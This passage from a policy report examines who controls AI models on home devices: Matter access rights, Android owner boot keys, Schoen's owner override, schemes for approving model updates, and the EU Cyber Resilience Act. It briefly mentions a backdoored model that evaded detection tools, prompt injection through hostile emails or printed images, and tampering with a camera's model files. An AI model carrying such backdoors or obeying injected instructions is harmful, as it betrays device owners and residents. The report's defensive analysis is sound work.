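A thief who steals the owner's phone also has the key that signs approvals. A fingerprint or PIN protects the key, but a thief who has watched the owner enter the PIN can still open the door. The owner then has to use another device to revoke the phone's rights, so a household should set up a second administrator in advance, such as another adult's phone or a spare one at home. Each Matter device stores its own list of rights, so an offline lock will keep accepting the stolen phone until the change reaches it.

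Only six of the 21 agent systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, a commercial agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session.

People in the same home also have different rights. A child might be allowed to see who is at the door but not to open it. aiAuthZ's roles could express this if each person signs with their own key. A shared family tablet makes that difficult, because the gateway would treat whoever picked it up as its registered user. Only one of the 21 systems in the survey accounts for a malicious user among several.

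Matter locks can distinguish people better than Matter's general rights can. A lock can store a separate PIN or card for each user, restrict a user to certain hours, and let a guest's code expire. It can also require two credentials, although one person may hold both.

None of this protects residents from an owner who misuses the device. An abusive partner who owns the camera can approve every request to share video, and a landlord can open a tenant's door with a valid signature. Neither Kodathala's design nor Ganesan's addresses harmful decisions by an authorised person. An audit log could help, but only if residents could read it and the owner couldn't delete it.

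Residents need some controls that work without the owner's permission, such as Matter's privacy mode. When the door is locked, someone inside can use this mode to block all operation from outside, and unlocking the door by hand ends it. But support varies between locks, and an administrator may be able to disable the button that activates the mode. A separate mechanical bolt would be harder to override.

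The owner doesn't always have full control either, because the Matter.js definitions allow a vendor's service to restrict what even an administrator may do on a managed device, such as a router supplied by an internet provider. An administrator who wants a restriction removed has to ask the service for a review. The device must give its owner or subscriber a way to manage the restrictions, but the vendor designs that method.

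## Owner-set boot keys and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

An owner who approves everything a camera's model does may still have no say in which model the camera runs. The vendor usually decides by signing the files or running the server that delivers them. Some Android phones let owners take over part of this decision by installing their own key for verified boot, the start-up check on the operating system. From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will give owners some control over updates, but not the right to choose a model.

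### How an owner installs a boot key

An Android phone checks its operating system at start-up against a key called the root of trust. The manufacturer keeps the secret half of this key and builds the public half into the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* describes an optional second key that belongs to the owner, which Google's Pixel phones support. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* gives the recommended warnings. On a Pixel 2, the process goes roughly like this:

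1. The owner asks to unlock the bootloader, the program that starts Android. The phone displays a warning with "Do not unlock" already selected, and the owner has to change the selection with the volume keys and confirm it with the power button. If nobody responds within 30 seconds, the phone stays locked.
2. The phone erases the owner's data. The owner then stores the public half of the new key in a reserved part of the phone, which accepts changes only while the bootloader is unlocked.
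3. The owner installs a version of Android signed with the secret half.
4. The owner locks the bootloader again. This brings up another warning and erases the data a second time.

From then on, the phone starts only versions of Android signed with the owner's key or the manufacturer's. An owner could leave the phone unlocked, but it would then also start software with no valid signature, including software that an intruder has altered.

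Whenever the phone starts with the owner's key, a yellow screen warns for ten seconds that the phone is loading a different operating system. It also shows the first eight digits of a hash of the key, so the owner can check that nobody has swapped the key. Eight hexadecimal digits allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so an attacker could probably generate a key that matches. Swapping the key would also erase the phone's data, which would be a clearer sign of a swap.

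The owner also needs someone to sign updates. Few people build their own version of Android, so most would install one from another publisher, who holds the private key. Choosing a different vendor has some value, but they would still depend on one. And because the device still accepts the manufacturer's key, the owner's key can't block a bad version that the manufacturer has signed.

### Models that arrive after start-up

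The Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity* requires verified boot to extend up to the system partition, so an owner who builds their own Android could replace a model stored there and sign it along with the rest of the build.

The start-up check doesn't cover models that the phone downloads later, such as SafetyCore's. The owner's boot key can still affect them indirectly, because the owner's version of Android could leave out the service that downloads them or load only model files the owner has approved.

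Android's separate fs-verity feature can check a single file against a trusted key. A copy of Android's rules hosted by the phone company Unplugged indicates that devices must support this kind of check, except some older ones. But someone must sign the model file, and the app must require the check before loading it. The owner gains control only if the app accepts the owner's key.

### Schoen's owner override

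People have argued for more than twenty years over whether hardware security should protect a device from its owner. In the early 2000s, Microsoft and an industry consortium were designing "trusted computing" hardware for PCs. The hardware would isolate programs from one another, lock files to the software that created them and provide remote attestation, which proves to another party what software a computer is running.

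Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, welcomed most of this but objected to attestation. Attestation could help the owner by revealing that a virus had altered a program, but it could also reveal to a website that the owner had chosen a different browser, and the website could then refuse to serve them. At the time, people got round such demands by having their browser identify itself as Microsoft's, which reliable attestation would prevent.

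Schoen's remedy was the "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer have the security chip attest to any software they liked, whatever was really running. The name had already appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting the owner replace the recorded hashes before the chip signs them. A virus can't be physically present to use the override, so attestation would still expose changes that the owner didn't know about. A company that owns its employees' computers would hold the override and could still enforce its rules on them.

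Schoen admitted that the override had drawbacks. Game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, and research projects that borrow volunteers' computers could not rely on the results. Rules that protect people from their own mistakes would also be hard to enforce. Schoen thought this acceptable because PCs had never offered these things. The companies involved resisted the idea.

*Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, agreed that the override would keep most of the security benefits. One reader wondered whether the override was needed, given how quickly people had learned to modify game consoles. But such workarounds rely on flaws that intruders may also be able to use, whereas the override requires the owner's credentials.

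Schoen's objection applies to TZ-LLM, the enclave designed to stop a phone's owner from stealing the model. With the override, though, an owner could modify the phone, have it attest that nothing had changed, receive the vendor's model and copy it. Vendors would probably respond by keeping their best models on their own servers, where owners have even less control. The override is easier to defend for an enclave that holds the owner's messages, since the owner has little reason to steal from it.

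Android's owner-set key provides only part of what Schoen wanted, because it lets owners change the software but not conceal the change. The bootloader reports to Android which kind of key it used, and Google's device-management interface has separate codes for phones in their original state, phones with an owner's key and unlocked phones.

### Tricked owners and refused devices

A criminal posing as technical support could talk an owner into installing a hostile operating system. This would be difficult on a phone, because the owner would have to get through two warnings, lose all their data and then ignore the yellow screen every time the phone started. Someone who bought a used phone with another person's key on it would see the same screen.

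These safeguards don't transfer well to a camera. Most cameras have no screen, so the warning would have to appear in the owner's phone app. Requiring physical presence is a much weaker safeguard for a doorbell, since a burglar can reach its buttons. When Schoen's idea first appeared, the blog Freedom to Tinker singled out physical presence as needing more discussion. Erasing the data protects a phone's owner from a thief, but on a doorbell it could destroy the recording of the burglar. A doorbell should therefore accept a new key only with approval from the owner's phone, and keep its recordings when the key changes.

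A service that can see the yellow state, such as a bank's or an employer's, may also block the phone, even if the phone's new software is safer than the original. The override would prevent that, but would also let an owner deceive an employer that has a good reason to check, such as a hospital that sends patients' records to staff phones.

The main objection for models is that few owners can judge whether one is safe. Specialised tools missed the HAMLOCK backdoor, so an owner could not find it by inspecting the weights. Owners could rely on someone else, such as a consumer organisation that tests models and signs the ones it recommends. They could then choose whom to trust, although the organisation could also miss a backdoor.

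### Two signatures, or a right to refuse and reverse

A device could combine the vendor's judgement with the owner's by requiring both signatures on a model. If $V$ means that the vendor's signature is valid and $O$ that the owner's is, Android's rule for operating systems and the stricter rule are

$$\text{either key: } V \lor O \qquad\qquad \text{both keys: } V \land O$$

Suppose the vendor has a 1 per cent chance of signing a hostile model and the owner has a 5 per cent chance of being tricked into signing one. If the two are independent, the device has about a 6 per cent chance of accepting a hostile model under the first rule. Under the second, both have to sign the same hostile model, so the risk is at most 0.05 per cent.

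The second figure is far too optimistic, because the two signatures aren't independent. Owners will tend to sign whatever the vendor sends. If they approve 95 per cent of the vendor's models without checking, the risk is 0.95 per cent, hardly better than relying on the vendor alone. Requiring both signatures also lets the vendor block any model the owner wants to install, and if the vendor goes out of business, nobody can install a new one.

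Alternatively, the vendor could sign models as usual, but the owner could refuse a new one or go back to the previous one. The owner could decide without understanding the weights, just by noticing that the camera has started missing people or reading that other owners have had trouble.

Returning to an earlier model conflicts with rollback protection, which stops a device from starting old versions with known flaws. Android has a limited solution on some phones, which keep two copies of the system and return to the old one if an update fails. The phone must confirm that the new version starts properly before it blocks the old one. Similarly, a camera could keep its old model until the owner accepts the replacement. Restoring the old model after that should require the owner's approval, because an intruder might want to bring back a model with publicly known weaknesses.

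The table assumes that the check runs where an intruder with root access can't remove it.

| Who approves a new model | Intruder without a signing key | Compromised vendor | Careless owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Can't install an altered model | Can install a hostile model on every device | Can't let in a stranger's model |
| The vendor or the owner | Can't install an altered model | Can install a hostile model on every device | Can let in a stranger's model |
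| The vendor and the owner | Can't install an altered model | Needs each owner's approval, which most will give | Can't let in a stranger's model, but may leave updates waiting |
| The vendor, but the owner may refuse or reverse | Can't install an altered model, but may restore a weak old one if that needs no approval | Can install a hostile model until owners refuse or reverse it | Can't let in a stranger's model, but may keep one with known flaws |

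For most homes, the last arrangement seems best because the owner has to act only when something is wrong. None of the four arrangements would stop an attack made through a printed picture or a hostile email.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. These are the parts closest to the cases in this report:

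| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Protect data, commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user", and report corruption | 11 December 2027 |
| Unauthorised access | Control access, for example with authentication, and report possible intrusions | 11 December 2027 |
| Known flaws | Release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
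| Updates | Fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years, and provide consumers with security updates free of charge | 11 December 2027 |
| Reporting | Notify the authorities of flaws that attackers are exploiting and of severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |

The requirements in the first four rows depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the manufacturer must justify leaving out any it considers inapplicable. They would still change some of the earlier cases. A company that released a new camera in the EU after December 2027 with a flaw it had already fixed in older models, as Wyze did in 2024, would have trouble arguing that it didn't know about the flaw. Unitree's statement that a fix might take years would be hard to reconcile with the duty to act without delay.

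### What applies in December 2026

So far, reporting is the only duty in the table that applies. The European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, sets out the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and for a severe incident, within a month.

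The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. This duty covers devices put on sale before the main rules begin. Those devices are otherwise exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so a camera sold this month may never have to meet the integrity rule.

The 24-hour reporting deadline may be hard to enforce. The reporting website opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law.

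A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers' break-ins to their own cameras, phones and robots don't meet that test, so the demonstrations on Wyze cameras, SafetyCore, Apple Intelligence and Gemini would not have triggered this duty.

The EU is discussing changes to incident reporting. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that this position replaces a proposed EU-wide portal with a national entry point in each country for incident reports under several EU laws. In late November, negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, so these changes are not yet law.

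### Home products under stricter assessment

Manufacturers must assess every product against the Act, but "important" products face a stricter procedure. The list includes several kinds of home device:

- general-purpose virtual assistants for the home
- home security products, such as door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms
- connected toys that can speak, film or track location
- wearable health monitors that aren't medical devices, and wearables for children

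The list also includes browsers and operating systems, but not household robots. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that only a product's core function determines its category. A robot that has a camera but mainly does something else would probably face the ordinary assessment, although an intruder could film the home with it just as well as with a security camera.

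Orrick notes that even under the stricter procedure, a manufacturer may assess the product itself, without an outside inspector, if it applies an official European standard to the core function and takes further measures against other risks. In late July 2026, no such standard was officially in place for the Act.

### Does a model count as part of the product?

The Act doesn't explicitly say whether model weights count as software. It defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". Weights are numbers, not instructions, so a vendor could argue that a file of weights isn't software.

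That argument probably wouldn't help the vendor much. The integrity rule covers stored data and configuration as well as programs, so it would protect the weights however they were classified. It would also cover the text files that HiddenLayer edited on the Wyze camera. Separate delivery is unlikely to matter either. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* quotes the Commission's view that hardware and software "supplied separately but intended to operate together" can form one product. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

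The Act may not cover a model that runs on a server. The guidance excludes software that people only access remotely, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. But the Act does cover remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for its development. An assistant that a company develops for its own speaker would probably be covered. The Go2's language model might not be, because OpenAI developed it and Unitree made the robot.

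### Declining or reversing an update

Where automatic security updates are appropriate, the manufacturer must turn them on by default, give owners an easy way to turn them off, and let owners postpone an update. The instructions must explain how to do so. Owners who decline security updates may remain exposed to flaws that the updates would fix.

The rules are vaguer about a new model meant to recognise more objects. Manufacturers must provide security fixes separately from new functions "where technically feasible", which could let an owner install a fix without the new model. But a model retrained to resist images designed to fool it may also behave differently on ordinary images, and then the fix can't be separated from the change in behaviour. The Act contains no general right to refuse new functions.

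Owners also have no right to go back to an earlier model. Manufacturers must keep each security update available for at least ten years and may keep public archives of old versions, but they don't have to make a device accept an old version. Users must normally be able to reset a product to its original state, which might bring back the first model, possibly along with flaws that later updates had fixed. For software products, a manufacturer may also limit its fixes to the latest version if users can move to it without extra cost, so an owner who stays on an old version could stop getting fixes.

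Anyone who substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's duties, according to Orrick. This should not affect owners who install a different AI model on their own camera, since the Act applies to products supplied commercially. A shop that sold cameras with replacement AI models might have to meet those duties itself.

### Control over what a model does

The phrase "not authorised by the user" concerns tampering, so it helps against an intruder who edits a camera's labels. It doesn't entitle the owner to choose the model, adjust its thresholds or decide which actions need approval. It also doesn't prevent a vendor from offering an owner-set key, because a change that the owner has signed is one that the user has authorised. The Act doesn't define "user", so it is unclear whose authorisation counts when one person owns the camera and others live with it.

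The Act is less clear about hostile input. It defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. If so, the ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities would be very hard to meet, because every vendor knows about prompt injection and nobody can fully prevent it. Vendors can reply that a weakness counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice. The AI Act, a separate EU law, sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't satisfy. According to Orrick, the Commission may issue guidance on how the two laws fit together.

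Orrick also reports that when a manufacturer can't adequately reduce a risk by other means, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For a home assistant that reads strangers' messages, this could mean removing its ability to open windows. The owner would be safer, but the manufacturer would have made the choice unless it let the owner decide which actions to allow.
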